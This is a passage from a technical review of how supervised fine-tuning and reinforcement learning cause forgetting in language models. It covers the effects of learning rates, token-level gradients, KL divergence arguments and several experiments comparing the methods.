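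The Countdown rows compare two kinds of answer as well as two training methods, and the format of the supplied answers probably affected the figures a lot. Joshi, Srebro and Malach (2026), in *Tune for Retention, Not Just Gain*, left Countdown out of their replication because the SFT answers that Chen and colleagues released for it contain no reasoning. A model trained on 10,000 prompts with such answers could well learn to answer everything tersely, which would ruin its conversational ability. It would also do worse at the puzzle than a GRPO model that could reason before answering, and SFT's gain was less than half of GRPO's.

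### Whether SFT was badly tuned

The main objection to these results is that the SFT learning rates were too high. Chen and colleagues anticipated this and retrained models at 10⁻⁴ and at 10⁻⁵, for two epochs and for ten. The lower rate reduced forgetting but missed the target score, even after ten epochs. However, they tested only these two rates. They also ran this check with SFT on the starting model's own earlier answers, whereas the SFT columns in the table come from training on the 70-billion-parameter model's answers.

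Lin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *SFT Doesn't Always Hurt General Capabilities*, came to a different conclusion using lower learning rates. They trained three models of 3 to 4 billion parameters to calculate medical scores from patient notes. At a learning rate of 5 × 10⁻⁶, the models averaged 55.8% on the medical task and 38.1% on general benchmarks. At 10⁻⁶, they averaged 2.4 points less on the medical task (53.4%) but 31 points more on the general benchmarks (69.2%). Shenfeld and colleagues used one of the same models, the 3-billion-parameter Qwen 2.5, but their lowest SFT learning rate was ten times the 10⁻⁶ that Lin, Wang and colleagues used. Learning rates aren't strictly comparable across datasets and batch sizes, but Shenfeld and colleagues' sweep may have missed the range where SFT does best.

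Lin and colleagues also derive a bound that suggests why smaller steps help. Let Δ be the improvement on the new data, measured as a fall in loss, and λ the size of each step in the model's distribution. Under some simplifying assumptions,

increase in loss on general data ≤ k₁Δ + k₂Δ²λ

where k₁ and k₂ depend on the model and the data. For a fixed improvement, smaller steps shrink the second term but leave the first alone. The bound thus allows some forgetting however small the steps are, and Lin and colleagues did find cases where a low rate failed to remove it. As an upper limit, though, it can't prove that larger steps must forget more.

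*Forgetting in Language Models* (2026) tests the same idea more cleanly by holding new-task performance exactly fixed. The experiment took very small models (6 million parameters) trained on English and trained them on Spanish at different learning rates until all reached the same loss. Models trained at lower rates forgot less English, but each further reduction in the rate helped less. Lower rates also required more training steps to reach that loss.

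None of this work includes reinforcement learning, so it can't show whether the gap between the methods would close. Joshi and colleagues tested this by rerunning four of Chen and colleagues' comparisons, with three random seeds each. They first reproduced the heavy forgetting under SFT, using learning rates from the released training script. For the 8-billion-parameter model, that rate was 5 × 10⁻⁵, ten times the rate in Chen and colleagues' paper. They then changed only the learning rate and the batch size. Each cell in the table below gives the change on the new task, then the average change on the five untrained tasks.

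| Model and new task | SFT, original settings | SFT, lower rate and batch size | GRPO |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama 3.1 8B, MMLU | +9.3 / −33.0 | +12.1 / +0.6 | +12.0 / −1.2 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, IFEval | +22.6 / −25.9 | +18.2 / −1.6 | +21.4 / −2.0 |
| Llama 3.2 1B, MMLU | +4.3 / −24.0 | +6.2 / −2.7 | +8.7 / −0.1 |
| Llama 3.2 1B, IFEval | +26.3 / −20.8 | +24.6 / −3.9 | +21.6 / −0.3 |

With the original settings, SFT lost between 21 and 32 points more than GRPO. With the gentler settings, it lost at most 4 points more, and on the larger model it lost slightly less than GRPO. On MMLU, the gentler settings also raised the new-task score, so the original ones were worse on both measures. GRPO still has an edge, because it gained more on the new task and lost less for the small model on MMLU, and for the larger model on IFEval it gained three points more and lost about the same amount. GRPO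 was also run at only one setting per task, so it might also improve with tuning.

This is strong evidence that most of the forgetting in Chen and colleagues' MMLU and IFEval runs came from the training settings. It is weaker evidence against Shenfeld and colleagues' results, because they compared frontiers, but one of their findings conflicts with a result from Joshi and colleagues. Shenfeld and colleagues repeated the SFT half of their chemistry experiment on Qwen models of 3, 7 and 14 billion parameters and reported that high accuracy required substantial forgetting at every size. Joshi and colleagues trained the 7-billion-parameter model on questions from the same source, using a learning rate and batch size within Shenfeld and colleagues' grid. Accuracy rose from 33.9% to 68.6%, while the average over nine old abilities fell by only 1.4 points.

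Part of the answer may be that the SFT frontier is very steep at its end. When Joshi and colleagues picked the setting with the best chemistry score, regardless of the effect on old abilities, accuracy rose another 2.2 points and the score on old abilities fell another 7.1. SFT would therefore look harmless in a comparison at 68% accuracy and destructive in one at 71%. The small average loss also hides a 9-point fall in instruction following, which was partly offset by a 6-point rise in programming.

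The measured loss also depends on which old tasks are tested. At the highest learning rate, Joshi and colleagues found losses of 20 to 49 points on tests that require a written answer, such as maths, programming and the safety sets, but only 3 to 8 points on tests with fixed options. Four of Shenfeld and colleagues' six benchmarks have fixed options. Nearly all of Chen and colleagues' untrained tasks require a written answer, which is probably one reason their losses are so large.

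Researchers can also limit forgetting and compare how much each method learns. Joshi and colleagues did this for SFT and self-distillation fine-tuning (SDFT), a method from a later paper by Shenfeld and others. In SDFT, the model writes its own answers and learns to match the token probabilities of a copy of itself that is given the reference answer. It is on-policy, like reinforcement learning, but uses no reward. On questions from the American bar exam, with forgetting limited to 3 points, SFT gained 7.3 points and SDFT gained 18.5. With a 2-point limit, the gains were 7.3 and 8.6, so the size of SDFT's advantage depends heavily on the limit. On chemistry and tool use, the two methods were about equal at the 3-point limit.

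Safety scores followed the same pattern. On WildGuardTest, which tests refusal of harmful prompts, the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model started at 77.2%. After chemistry training at the setting that best balanced gain and loss, it scored 75.1% with SFT and 73.0% with SDFT. After training on the bar exam, it scored 65.2% with SFT and 70.9% with SDFT. How much well-tuned SFT weakens refusal can therefore depend on the training task.

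A low learning rate doesn't always help. In *Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT* (2026), one epoch of SFT on a 14-billion-parameter Qwen3 model reduced instruction following from 64.2% to 54.3% at a rate of 5 × 10⁻⁵ and to 40.5% at 10⁻⁵. The lower rate also gave a smaller gain on competition maths, and a second epoch barely restored instruction following. The model was pretrained but not yet a finished assistant, so the result may apply more to the first SFT stage than to later adaptation.

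For a developer, the practical difference between the methods is how easy it is to choose settings that cause forgetting. Joshi and colleagues found that SFT settings within 3 points of the best new-task score could cause anything from mild to catastrophic forgetting, so that score alone is not enough to choose settings safely. They looked for training measurements that would predict the forgetting, such as the size of the weight changes or the loss on the new task, and found none. Avoiding severe forgetting meant testing old abilities, and a developer can only test the ones they think of. SDFT tolerated a wider range of learning rates, though it could also cause severe forgetting. Nobody has yet published an equally thorough sweep of settings for GRPO on these tasks.

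### Scale, rewards and the source of the answers

Shenfeld, Chen and Joshi and their colleagues directly compared SFT with reinforcement learning only on language models of at most 8 billion parameters. Their 14-billion-parameter runs tested SFT alone or compared it with SDFT. *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026) compares SFT with reinforcement learning on a 12-billion-parameter Gemma 3 model and a 14-billion-parameter Qwen3 model. SFT again caused more forgetting, and far more on Gemma than on Qwen. The paper attributes this difference to the SFT answers, which came from a larger Qwen3 model and so suited the smaller Qwen model better. The Gemma model had also already been trained as an assistant, while the Qwen model was only pretrained, so Gemma may have had more to forget. On GPQA-Diamond, a set of hard science questions outside the training task, the Qwen model trained by SFT beat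 the models trained by reinforcement learning.

Models trained with reinforcement learning may forget less partly because they learn the new task more slowly. *Mechanistic origins of catastrophic forgetting* (2026), which again used Qwen 2.5 3B-Instruct on science questions, found that SFT led to faster learning but more forgetting than reinforcement learning. Unless the two runs ended at the same score on the new task, the difference in forgetting could reflect how much each model had learned, which a frontier is meant to control for. *Endogenous Forgetting in RL Post-Training* found that models trained with reinforcement learning also lost the ability to solve some of the maths problems they were training on. They kept solving new problems, but there were more and more that they lost and never regained, and the share they could solve within 32 attempts fell.

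None of the three groups that directly compared the methods trained a model by RLHF. AlpacaEval's prompts resemble the open-ended requests used in RLHF, but Chen and colleagues used them only for testing.

For SFT, most of the training answers came from another model. Part of the forgetting could come from imitating another model's style, in which case training on answers in the model's own style should cause less forgetting. Chen and colleagues' results on this are mixed. After training on instruction following, the 1-billion-parameter Llama model lost 26.2 points on other tasks when the larger Llama had written the answers, but only 6.9 when the answers were its own, sampled before training began. After training on MMLU, it lost 28.9 points with the larger model's answers and 34.6 with its own.

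## How imitating a fixed answer moves probabilities

Part of the forgetting under SFT probably comes from the loss itself, which applies the same rule to every token of a supplied answer, whoever wrote the answer.

### The push on one token

At each position in an answer, the model computes a score, called a logit, for every token in the vocabulary. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the sum of the exponentials. If the supplied token has probability p, one step of SFT raises its logit in proportion to 1 − p and lowers every other token's logit in proportion to that token's probability.

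Reinforcement learning can only reinforce a token that the model samples. Suppose the same token earns a reward of 1 and all others earn 0. Under REINFORCE, the simplest policy-gradient method, the model samples the rewarded token with probability p, and the update is then identical to the SFT update. If it samples any other token, there is no update. The expected push is therefore p times the SFT push, or p(1 − p).

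GRPO pushes harder than this on unlikely tokens because it divides each reward by the spread of rewards in its group. Davis and Recht (2025) show in *What is the objective of reasoning with reinforcement learning?* that GRPO in effect maximises the arcsine of the square root of the success probability p. Differentiating that gives a push proportional to √(p(1 − p)).

| Probability of the token | SFT | REINFORCE, expected | GRPO, large groups |
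| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.9 | 0.10 | 0.09 | 0.30 |
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.50 |
| 0.1 | 0.90 | 0.09 | 0.30 |
| 0.01 | 0.99 | 0.0099 | 0.10 |

At a probability of 0.01, the SFT push is 100 times the REINFORCE push and ten times the GRPO push. Above 0.5, the GRPO push is larger than the SFT push. These are averages, and the GRPO push varies widely from group to group when groups are small. With five answers per prompt and a success rate of 1%, about 95% of groups contain no correct answer, so their rewards don't change the model.

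Unlikely tokens also account for most of the drift. If training raises a token's probability from 0.9 to 0.99 and scales the alternatives down evenly, KL(start || tuned) at that position is 0.14 nats. If the probability rises from 0.01 to 0.99 instead, the KL is 4.5 nats.

The gap between the methods is far larger for whole answers. If a supplied answer has 200 tokens and the model gives each one a probability of 0.9, it would write the complete answer less than once in a billion attempts. Reinforcement learning would almost never reinforce that answer, but would reinforce whichever successful answers the model did produce. SFT trains on all 200 tokens however unlikely the model is to write the complete answer itself.

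Strong pushes on unlikely tokens may not move a model far, though, because pushes can cancel. If the data continue the same text with a given token a fraction f of the time, and the model gives that token probability p, the average push on its logit is f − p. If f and p are both 0.01, one push of +0.99 offsets 99 pushes of −0.01. Pushes rarely cancel like this in real datasets, because a particular stretch of text usually occurs only once. f is then 1 for the token that follows it, and SFT keeps pushing that token's probability towards 1 for as long as training continues.

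### Reweighting the unlikely tokens

*On the Generalization of SFT* (Wu, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) rewrites the SFT update as a policy gradient. The same update would result from sampling answers from the model, rewarding only exact matches with the supplied answer, and weighting each match by 1/p, where p is the model's probability of giving that answer. The weight makes up for how rarely matches occur. On this reading, SFT is reinforcement learning with a reward that grows as the supplied answer becomes less likely.

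Wu and colleagues offer this rewriting as a theoretical interpretation, but they also attribute excessively large gradients and unstable training to the 1/p weight. The algebra gives little support for that. If a match turns up once in 100 draws, its weight of 100 cancels out its rarity, and the SFT push on a logit never exceeds 1. The weight would make updates vary widely if a program estimated them by sampling, but SFT doesn't sample. The rewriting also doesn't make SFT on-policy, because the model still predicts each token after the supplied answer's earlier tokens rather than its own, as *Rethinking Token Reweighting for SFT* (2026) points out.

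The proposed remedy, dynamic fine-tuning (DFT), multiplies each token's loss by p, which turns the SFT push into p(1 − p). Wu and colleagues trained models on 100,000 worked maths solutions and tested them on five maths benchmarks. A 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen maths model averaged 15.9% before training, 18.0% after SFT and 31.6% after DFT.

Whether this helps depends on what the model already knows. *Beyond Log Likelihood* (Li, Qiu and colleagues, 2025) compared the SFT loss with a loss that maximises p, which produces the same updates as DFT. On maths, where the models gave the training tokens an average probability of about 0.8 before any fine-tuning, maximising p worked much better. For a 7-billion-parameter Qwen maths model, it gave an average accuracy of 36.5%, against 22.7% with the SFT loss. Keeping the SFT loss but skipping every token with a probability below 0.2 gave 38.2%, so training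 on the unlikely tokens was lowering accuracy. On medical reasoning, where the average probability was about 0.5, the two losses performed about equally. On puzzles with text drawn in large letters made of smaller characters, the average was about 0.01 and the SFT loss worked better, because a model that has almost everything to learn needs the large updates this loss makes on unlikely tokens.

Those experiments measured performance on the new task, so they provide little evidence about forgetting. Diao, Yang and colleagues (2026) did measure forgetting in *Entropy-Adaptive Fine-Tuning*. They argue that a token can have low probability either because the model spreads probability over many tokens or because it puts nearly all of it on a different token. Entropy, a measure of how spread out a distribution is, is high in the first case and low in the second. Diao and colleagues call tokens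 with both low probability and low entropy "confident conflicts". Their example is a model that gives "ball" a high probability but is trained to produce "truncated icosahedron". These tokens form a clear cluster in SFT data but not in answers sampled from the model.

Suppose the supplied token has a probability of 0.01. If one rival has 0.98, SFT pushes the supplied token's logit up by 0.99 and the rival's down by 0.98. If 99 rivals have 0.01 each, it pushes each of their logits down by only 0.01. Diao and colleagues attribute the damage in the first case to very large gradients, but the gradient over all the logits is only about 1.4 times as large as in the second. It may matter more that the first update overrides a firm prediction, which the model may rely on in many other contexts.

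When Diao and colleagues removed from the loss the tokens in the bottom 15% for both probability and entropy, forgetting nearly disappeared. They conclude that these tokens are the main cause of forgetting. But the model may have forgotten less because it learned less. A related variant, which skipped the 15% of tokens with the lowest entropy, scored 65.6% on maths, below the 68.3% that the 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model seems to have started with. Their full method, EAFT, is better evidence. It multiplies each token's loss by its entropy, scaled to lie between 0 and 1, so tokens with low probability and low entropy still count a little. Each cell below gives the change in average maths score, then the change on three general benchmarks, in percentage points.

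| Starting model | SFT | DFT | EAFT |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen3 4B | +1.1 / −4.6 | −4.8 / −3.0 | +1.0 / −1.0 |
| Qwen2.5 32B | +22.7 / −3.2 | +11.5 / −4.1 | +21.7 / −1.1 |
| GLM4 9B | +5.6 / −6.0 | +1.9 / −8.4 | +4.9 / −3.9 |

EAFT learned almost as much as SFT and forgot less on all three models. DFT learned less than SFT on all three and forgot more on two of them. The DFT result counts against the simple explanation that SFT forgets because it pushes too hard on unlikely tokens, since DFT removes that push. The table compares only versions of SFT and includes no reinforcement learning runs.

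Researchers still disagree about which tokens to emphasise. In *InfoSFT*, Sabbaghi, Pappas and colleagues (2026) give the most weight to tokens of medium probability. They argue that the model has already learned the likely tokens and that the least likely ones cause instability. Under their formula, a token with probability 0.5 gets a weight of about 1.3, one at 0.01 gets 0.07, and one above 0.93 gets none. On science questions, this gave a better trade-off between learning and forgetting than SFT did across a range of training settings. A survey, *Supervised Fine-Tuning for Reasoning Large Language Models* (2026), describes another method, RankTuner, that gives extra weight to tokens with low probability and low entropy, which EAFT suppresses. *Why Supervised Fine-Tuning Fails to Learn* (2026) reports that confident errors resist correction under ordinary SFT, so a developer who wants to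 fix a model's mistakes has reason to emphasise these tokens. Diao and colleagues also warn that EAFT would protect a confident mistake as readily as a fact.

### Forward and reverse KL

The averaged push, f − p, vanishes when the model's probabilities match the frequencies in the data. Over whole answers, this is what minimising the forward KL means:

average SFT loss = KL(target || model) + entropy of the target

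The entropy depends only on the data, so training can reduce the loss only by reducing the KL. For RLHF with its penalty, the corresponding identity is

RLHF objective = −β × KL(model || target) + a constant

where the target is the reweighted starting model. Lambert notes that this second identity holds only with the penalty, so it doesn't cover RLVR without one.

Forward and reverse KL penalize different errors. Suppose the target gives two answers a probability of 0.5 each, and the model gives the second answer only 0.01. The forward KL is 1.61 nats and the reverse KL is 0.64. As the model's probability for the second answer goes to zero, the forward KL grows without limit, while the reverse KL levels off at about 0.69. Forward KL is called mass-covering because it forces a model to put some probability on everything in the target. Reverse KL is called mode-seeking because a model can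 settle on one cluster of answers, or mode, and ignore the rest with only a small penalty. Most of the experiments found that reinforcement learning causes less forgetting than SFT, which is the opposite of what this difference would suggest.

Chen and colleagues ran a simulation with bell curves in place of language models to look for an explanation. The ideal outcome had two humps. The old hump, centred at −3 with 75% of the probability, represented existing abilities, and the new hump, centred at 3.5 with 25%, represented the new task. They trained the model until its overlap with the new hump, on a scale from 0 to 1, had risen by 0.9, then measured how far its overlap with the old hump had fallen. Forward-KL training used samples from the new hump, while reverse-KL training used samples from the model itself.

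When the model was a single bell curve on the old hump, the usual intuition held, and forward KL lost less of the overlap (0.64) than reverse KL (0.70). A single curve can reach the new hump only by stretching or moving away from the old one, and forward KL stretched it more. Chen and colleagues then gave the model two curves, one near the old hump and a spare one at 0.5. Forward KL lost 0.12 of the overlap because it moved probability out of the old curve to cover the new data. Reverse KL lost almost none because it moved the spare curve to the new hump and left the old curve in place. Chen and colleagues consider the two-curve case more realistic because a language model can produce many distinct kinds of answer.

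The result depends on the settings. The forward-KL run that lost 0.12 used a learning rate 15 times that of the reverse-KL run. At the lower rate, forward KL did not learn the new hump at all. Reverse KL also began to forget when the spare curve started four to six units from its destination instead of three.

The choice of target probably matters more than the direction of the KL. Balasubramanian and Kasiviswanathan (2026), in *A Quantitative Characterization of Forgetting in Post-Training*, analyse a similar two-part model mathematically. Let w be the share of probability that the model gives to old behaviour. If old and new answers don't overlap and the SFT data contain only new ones, then

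KL(new data || model) = log[1 / (1 − w)] + a term that does not depend on w

At w = 0.75, the first term is 1.39 nats. It falls to zero only at w = 0, so the best solution discards the old behaviour completely, even if the model already represents both kinds of answer perfectly. Balasubramanian and Kasiviswanathan's reverse-KL objective keeps the old behaviour, but its target is a mixture that already contains the old behaviour in the desired proportion. KL in either direction is zero only when the model equals its target, so with a flexible enough model, the target determines the final behaviour and the direction affects only how training reaches it. Reverse KL towards the new data alone would also erase the old behaviour, and they show that SFT on data with 20% old examples would retain a 20% share of old behaviour.

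For a language model, this describes competition between answers to the same prompt. The experiments measure forgetting mostly on other prompts, which training affects only through the shared weights. A distribution over answers to one prompt doesn't include those weights, so it can't show how training on that prompt changes the answers to others.

### Fitting the style of correct answers

In *Learning Style, Forgetting Semantics*, Liang, Jin and colleagues (2026) analyse a model simple enough to trace the effect through shared weights. They ask whether SFT can cause forgetting when every training answer is correct. For instance, "4", "four" and "The answer is 4" all correctly answer "2 + 2", but whoever writes the training answers may prefer one of them.

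In this model, each prompt is a list of numbers and each answer is a single token. The tokens fall into two classes of meaning, with several styles in each class. A token's logit is a weighted sum of the prompt's numbers, and each token has its own weights. All tasks share one rule for which class is correct, but differ in their typical prompts and the styles the teacher prefers.

For a given prompt and model, SFT and reinforcement learning shift probability between the classes in the same direction. The reinforcement-learning step equals the SFT step multiplied by the probability of the correct class, as in the one-token example. The methods differ within a class because reinforcement learning rewards every correct style equally, whereas SFT makes the teacher's usual style more likely than the others. A model that starts out equally likely to use each correct style therefore stays that way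 under reinforcement learning.

That preference spreads beyond the new task because logits are weighted sums over the prompt. SFT shifts the favourite's weights in the direction of the new task's average prompt, which also raises the favourite's logit on any old prompt that points partly the same way. Suppose the correct class leads by 1.0 on meaning for an old prompt. If SFT has added 1.5 to the favourite style of the wrong class and 0.2 to that of the correct class, the wrong answer now wins by 0.3, even though SFT used only correct answers to the new task.

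Liang and colleagues prove that this happens when both methods start from a model that makes no errors and has no style preferences, the new task's average prompt is not zero, and the teacher has a stronger preference in one class than in the other. With sampling noise averaged away, SFT then causes errors on the old task for at least an initial period of training, while reinforcement learning causes none. With small enough steps, continued SFT eventually brings the errors back to zero.

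They also simulated eight tasks in sequence, with 12 possible tokens and prompts of 24 numbers. With noise averaged away, SFT caused forgetting at every learning rate they tried, and reinforcement learning caused none. With only 25 prompts per task, both caused forgetting, but reinforcement learning caused less at each learning rate. Its average error over all eight tasks was also lower, so the reduced forgetting wasn't simply a result of learning less. When the teachers had no preferred styles, the difference in forgetting disappeared in the noise-free runs.

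The proof covers only a linear model that outputs one token. In a real language model, training also changes how the network represents prompts, and an assistant is already much more likely to use some styles than others when training starts. The proof also assumes that the reward ignores style. This assumption fits RLVR much better than RLHF, because a learned reward may well favour some styles. Within these limits, the proof shows that a model can forget even when the answers it is trained on are correct.

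### How much an example specifies

Style is part of a larger difference in how much information each method supplies. Thinking Machines' *LoRA Without Regret* estimates that a supervised example supplies information roughly in proportion to its number of tokens, while a policy-gradient reward supplies about one bit per answer. If the model gives every token in a 500-token answer a probability of 0.8, the answer contains about 160 bits that the model couldn't have predicted. A pass-or-fail reward contains at most one bit, and only 0.08 bits if the model passes 1% of the time. For very long tasks, the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* estimates less than one bit per million generated tokens.

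Thinking Machines, an AI company, tested a consequence of this using LoRA, which freezes a model's weights and trains a small set of added ones. It ran reinforcement learning on about 10,000 maths problems with 32 answers each, which yields at most 320,000 bits of information. The smallest possible LoRA for an 8-billion-parameter Llama model has about 3 million trainable numbers, which should be more than enough to store that information, and it matched the results of training all the weights.

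*How Can LLM RL Work Despite Information Theoretic Inefficiency* (2026), an essay that describes itself as speculative, adds that a reward's single bit is entirely about success at the task, whereas most of the bits in a supplied answer concern incidental wording. In the model that Liang and colleagues simulated, for example, choosing between two classes takes one bit, and choosing among six styles takes up to 2.6 more. SFT fits both the class and the style, and fitting the style causes the forgetting.

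However, the bit count has serious gaps as an explanation of drift. Thinking Machines measured how well models learned the new task, not drift or forgetting. A small amount of information can also cause a large change. For example, one bit can determine whether a model stays as it is or answers everything in French. Joshi and colleagues removed most of the forgetting in their reruns by changing only the learning rate and batch size, while the amount of information in the supplied answers stayed the same.

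Counting tokens also gives the wrong prediction for SFT on answers newly sampled from the model itself. These answers specify every token too, yet Chen and colleagues found little forgetting when they sampled new ones at the start of each training pass. It works better to count only the information an answer adds to the model's existing distribution. When a program samples answers from the current model and keeps the correct ones, the only new information in each is that it was correct, which is one bit if half of all attempts are correct.

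## Why training on a model's own answers keeps it closer to where it started

When a program samples answers from a model and keeps only the correct ones, their proportions relative to one another stay the same. Shenfeld and colleagues use this to explain why reinforcement learning tends to cause less drift than SFT. The explanation is exact for one idealised round of filtering and only approximate for real training. Later experiments suggest that sampling from the model doesn't limit drift unless the training target is also close to the model.

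### The closest fully correct model

Suppose a model can give four answers to a prompt. A and B are correct and have probabilities of 0.30 and 0.02, while C and D are wrong and have probabilities of 0.60 and 0.08. We could make the model always answer correctly by keeping only its correct samples and training it to match their frequencies, or by applying SFT with B as the only supplied answer.

| | Starting model | Trained to match its correct samples | SFT on B alone |
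| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A (correct) | 0.30 | 0.9375 | 0 |
| B (correct) | 0.02 | 0.0625 | 1 |
| C (wrong) | 0.60 | 0 | 0 |
| D (wrong) | 0.08 | 0 | 0 |
| KL(tuned ‖ start), nats | 0 | 1.14 | 3.91 |

Both tuned models are fully accurate, but SFT has moved more than three times as far. Shenfeld and colleagues prove a lemma that no fully correct distribution can be closer to the starting model than the filtered one. Let S be the set of correct answers and start(S) their total probability, here 0.32. Any distribution q that gives only correct answers satisfies

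KL(q || start) = KL(q || start rescaled within S) − log start(S)

The last term is the same for every q. The other term is zero only if q is the starting model with its wrong answers removed and the probabilities of its correct ones scaled up to sum to 1. The smallest possible drift is therefore −log 0.32, or 1.14 nats. This minimum depends only on how often the starting model is already right. It is 0.69 nats for a model that is right half the time and 4.6 nats for one that is right 1% of the time. This is one reason why reinforcement learning can also change a model a lot when the model rarely succeeds at the task.

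Under the lemma, SFT can also keep a model close to where it started. SFT on answer A alone would move the model 1.20 nats, which is almost the minimum. The model moves far when it is taught an answer it hardly ever gives, and a dataset written by someone else is likely to contain many of those.

### From filtered samples to policy gradients

The lemma covers a single round of filtering, after which the model matches the remaining samples perfectly. Reinforcement learning instead takes many small steps. To connect the two, Shenfeld and colleagues describe policy-gradient training as repeatedly discarding the current model's wrong answers and then fitting the model to the rest by minimising KL(remaining answers || model). Their theorem is that, under certain conditions, this process converges to the fully correct model with the smallest KL(tuned || start) among those the network can represent.

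The theorem assumes a finite set of answers, a reward of either 1 or 0, and a convex family of models. The proof also requires the models to form an exponential family, in which averaging two members' log-probabilities and rescaling gives another member. Shenfeld and colleagues acknowledge that neural networks don't generally form such a family. In addition, some member must be fully correct, and each fitting step must be exact, or the errors must add up to a finite total. But the proof also assumes that every model gives every answer some probability, so no model can be fully correct if wrong answers exist. The result can therefore hold only as a limit that training approaches.

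Small gradient steps can break the condition on errors, as the four-answer example shows. Suppose each answer has its own logit and training uses REINFORCE with very small steps. The model initially samples A 15 times as often as B, so A's logit rises 15 times as fast. By the time accuracy reaches 99%, the odds of A over B have risen from 15 to 1 to about 380 to 1, and with further training the model gives A almost every time. Exact filtering would have left the odds at 15 to 1. Even so, at 99% accuracy the model is only 1.13 nats from its start, close to the minimum of 1.08 for that accuracy. Ordinary policy gradients move the model too far towards answers it already favoured, whereas SFT moves it towards whatever the dataset contains.

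The theorem also uses the opposite direction of KL from KL(start || tuned), which best predicted forgetting in the image classifier. KL(start || tuned) is infinite for any fully correct model whose starting version sometimes made mistakes, so it can only compare models that still make some. *Toward Plasticity-Preserving KL Regularization for Capability Retention in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (2026) splits either direction of KL into three parts: the change in the overall success rate, the changes among correct answers, and the changes among wrong ones. For a given success rate, the last two parts are zero if the relative probabilities within each group stay the same, so the same model is closest to the start in both directions.

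The two KL directions differ in how much further away they place the alternatives. At 99% accuracy, the closest model in the example is 1.08 nats from the starting model by KL(tuned || start) and 2.51 by KL(start || tuned). If B instead makes up 99% of the correct answers, the figures are 3.74 and 3.81. KL(start || tuned) comes mostly from eliminating wrong answers, so it rises for any method that eliminates them thoroughly and is less sensitive to which correct answer the model prefers.

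### Separating the source of the answers from negative examples

Unlike SFT, GRPO trains on the model's own answers and makes wrong answers less likely. Shenfeld and colleagues tested all four combinations of these two features on the chemistry task with the 3-billion-parameter Qwen model.

| | Correct answers only | Correct and wrong answers |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Sampled from the current model | 1–0 REINFORCE | GRPO |
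| Fixed, from other models | SFT | SimPO |

1–0 REINFORCE, with its weights of 1 and 0, amounts to SFT on fresh correct samples. SimPO is a relative of DPO that needs no reference model. Its loss here was

SimPO loss = −log σ(log π(correct answer) − log π(wrong answer) − 1)

with correct answers from the SFT dataset and wrong ones from an external model. 1–0 REINFORCE had much the same trade-off between learning and forgetting as GRPO, and SimPO had much the same trade-off as SFT. Both on-policy methods also reached a given accuracy with less drift. Negative examples therefore don't explain the advantage of reinforcement learning, at least on this one task and model. The experiment leaves open whether it matters more who wrote the answers or that they were fresh, because the two rows of the table differ in both.

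In the digit-parity task, Shenfeld and colleagues separated the effect of the target from that of the training method. For each image, they calculated the fully correct distribution closest to the starting model's, sampled labels from it and ran SFT on those labels. This "oracle" SFT forgot less than reinforcement learning did. The choice of labels determines how far the target is from the starting model. For example, if a network spreads its probability evenly over the five even digits, labelling every even digit "0" gives a target with a KL divergence of log 5, or 1.61 nats, from the network, while spreading the labels evenly over all five gives a divergence of zero. SFT on labels generated by a network trained with reinforcement learning also matched that network's trade-off between learning the new task and forgetting old ones. Both datasets stayed fixed during training, so SFT can preserve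 old abilities if its answers define a target close to the starting model. Sampling from the current model is one way to get such a target.

Chen and colleagues ran a similar test on language models, which have far more possible answers than ten digits. They used SFT to train models on the answers generated during a GRPO run. These models gained slightly less on the new task than the GRPO-trained models and forgot slightly more.

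### How fresh the answers need to be

One of Chen and colleagues' baselines, Self-SFT, seems at first to contradict the lemma. It samples five answers to each prompt from the starting model and applies SFT to the correct ones. This is the same filtering as in the lemma, so the trained model should stay as close to the starting model as a fully correct model can. But on general knowledge, Self-SFT made the small Llama model forget even more than SFT on another model's answers did.

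This is probably because five samples represent a distribution over long texts poorly. Suppose a model has 1,000 equally likely ways of phrasing a correct answer and the file contains one of them. Matching the full distribution would leave the model where it started, but becoming certain of that one phrasing would give it a KL divergence from the original model of log 1,000, or 6.9 nats. Repeated passes over the file keep pushing the model towards the phrasings it contains, whereas fresh samples contain different phrasings each time, so their effects largely cancel.

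Chen and colleagues' Iterative-SFT draws new answers from the current model at the start of each pass. On the two Qwen models, trained on either instruction following or general knowledge, it roughly matched or exceeded SFT's accuracy, with mild forgetting at most. It ran for as many passes as it needed to match SFT, so less training alone doesn't explain why it forgot less. But part of the benefit may be that it tolerates harsh settings better, since Joshi and colleagues used gentler settings alone to avoid most of the forgetting on the same two tasks with Llama models.

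Sampling new answers only once per pass over the data may be too rare for some tasks. *On-Policy Supervised Fine-Tuning for Efficient Reasoning* (2026) trains models to reason in fewer words. Continual resampling from the current model shortened the reasoning quickly and kept accuracy. A variant with seven rounds, each a full pass over a new fixed dataset, shortened it only modestly and lost a lot of accuracy. These results concern the task being trained, so they aren't direct evidence about forgetting.

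The answers can also come from versions of the model other than the one being trained. Khan and colleagues ran ordinary SFT, saved ten checkpoints and sampled an answer to each prompt from every checkpoint. They then went back to the starting model and trained it on a mix of three-quarters sampled answers and one-quarter original supplied answers. They did not check whether the sampled answers were correct. The model retained more than it did under standard SFT or an iterative version, though less than under reinforcement learning.

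### The role of the KL penalty

The penalty in the RLHF objective discourages the model from moving away from its starting point, but forgetting can be low without it. Shenfeld and colleagues used no penalty in their GRPO runs and still found little forgetting. Chen and colleagues compared GRPO with penalty weights (β) of 0.05 and zero and found similar trade-offs for every model and task, except for the Llama models on instruction following.

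Lai, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Fine-Tuning Naturally Mitigates Forgetting in Continual Post-Training*, trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on seven image-question tasks one after another. Its average accuracy at the end was 60.0% after GRPO with the penalty and 59.5% without it. Training without the penalty became unstable on the last three tasks, and the researchers had to restart it several times from earlier checkpoints, so the close averages make that run look better than it was. The model trained without the penalty also did badly on POPE, a test of whether a model reports objects that aren't in the picture, when it reasoned before answering. It scored 74.2%, against 88.5% with the penalty and 86.6% before any training. When it answered directly, it did slightly better than the model trained with the penalty. The penalty seems unnecessary for most of the retention,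 but it can prevent occasional bad failures.

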